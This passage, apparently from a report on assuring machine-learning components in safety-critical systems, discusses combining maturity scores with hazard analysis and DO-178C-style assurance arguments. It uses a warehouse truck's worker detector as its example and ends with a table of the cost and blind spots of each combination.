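A second option is to withhold or limit the score until the team has completed a hazard analysis. Hills and colleagues already set similar conditions, which they call "gatekeepers", for assessing simulations. Before an assessment begins, the team should have defined the intended application, the customer and the customer's requirements, and ranked the physical effects that matter. Not having done so is a reason not to carry out the assessment. For a learned component, an organisation could add a hazard analysis to these conditions.

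DO-178C already bases the amount of work required on safety analysis. A separate safety process assigns the software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A software has 71 objectives, level B has 69, level C has 63, and level E has none. This directs effort to the most dangerous software, but a higher level makes developers check the program more thoroughly against its requirements, without establishing that the requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon warn that if the safety process assigns too low a level, developers are more likely to miss critical errors.

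A poor analysis can easily meet a condition of this kind. The Nimrod safety case, for example, included a hazard analysis that left many hazards open. An organisation could require that no serious hazard remain open and that the analysis cover the labels and training objective, but someone would still have to judge the analysis's quality. The NRC's staff had no criteria for judging quality when they tried STPA.

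### Maturity scores as evidence

An assurance argument can also combine the two approaches by using maturity scores as part of its evidence. Britain's nuclear industry already does something similar. According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, operators must produce safety cases, and the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards where a system's reliability depends heavily on software.

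The scores have to support the right claim. Holloway's reconstruction of DO-178C separated the primary argument, that the software is correct, from a confidence argument about how far to trust the primary one. He borrowed this division from researchers at the universities of York and Virginia. Of the 71 objectives for level A, he expected 21 to belong in the primary argument, 36 to belong in the confidence argument, and the other 14 to provide context. One objective in the confidence argument requires developers to show that their tests have exercised every statement in the program. A program could be correct even if the tests had not done so, but people would have less reason to believe it.

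Most maturity scores belong in the confidence argument. Suppose a team claims its warehouse truck is safe because the detector finds each worker in 95% of frames, which is enough for the truck to stop in time. High scores for data quality and testing are good reasons to trust the 95% figure, but they are not evidence that 95% is enough. A reviewer should reject an argument that uses the scores to support both claims.

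A team could also turn the whole scale into an argument without adding any reasoning. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, translated DO-178B, the previous version of the aviation standard, into an assurance case. According to Holloway, the structure followed the standard's chapters, and the top claim was that developers had taken the standard's considerations into account. This suited MITRE's purpose, which was to study how standards relate to assurance cases. But a team that did the same with a maturity scale would be arguing only that it had followed the scale, not that its component was safe.

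### What the combinations cost

No published study compares how much work these combinations take, but related work gives some idea. Booking.com's grading is almost automatic, while Google's STPA and the review of DeepMind's safety case each took months. The table gives estimates based on what each combination would involve.

| Combination | Additional work | Errors it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
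| A row for the validity of requirements | Little for level 1, but tests and outside reviewers for levels 2 and 3 | Hazards that neither the team nor the reviewers think of |
| A hazard analysis before scoring | Weeks or months of analysis | Wrong labels and metrics, if the analysts consider only the component's output |
| Maturity scores inside an argument | A full argument as well as the scoring | Wrong system requirements that the argument takes as given |

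An organisation that adopted all three could use the same hazard analysis to satisfy the condition for scoring, supply the links needed for level 1 and provide the starting point for the argument. But all three would then share that analysis's omissions. If the analysts forgot workers who kneel to pick up stock, the team could still link every requirement to a listed hazard, receive its score and argue that it had dealt with the whole list. The outside reviewers at level 3 should therefore start with accident records and the experience of warehouse staff, and make their own list of hazards before reading the team's.
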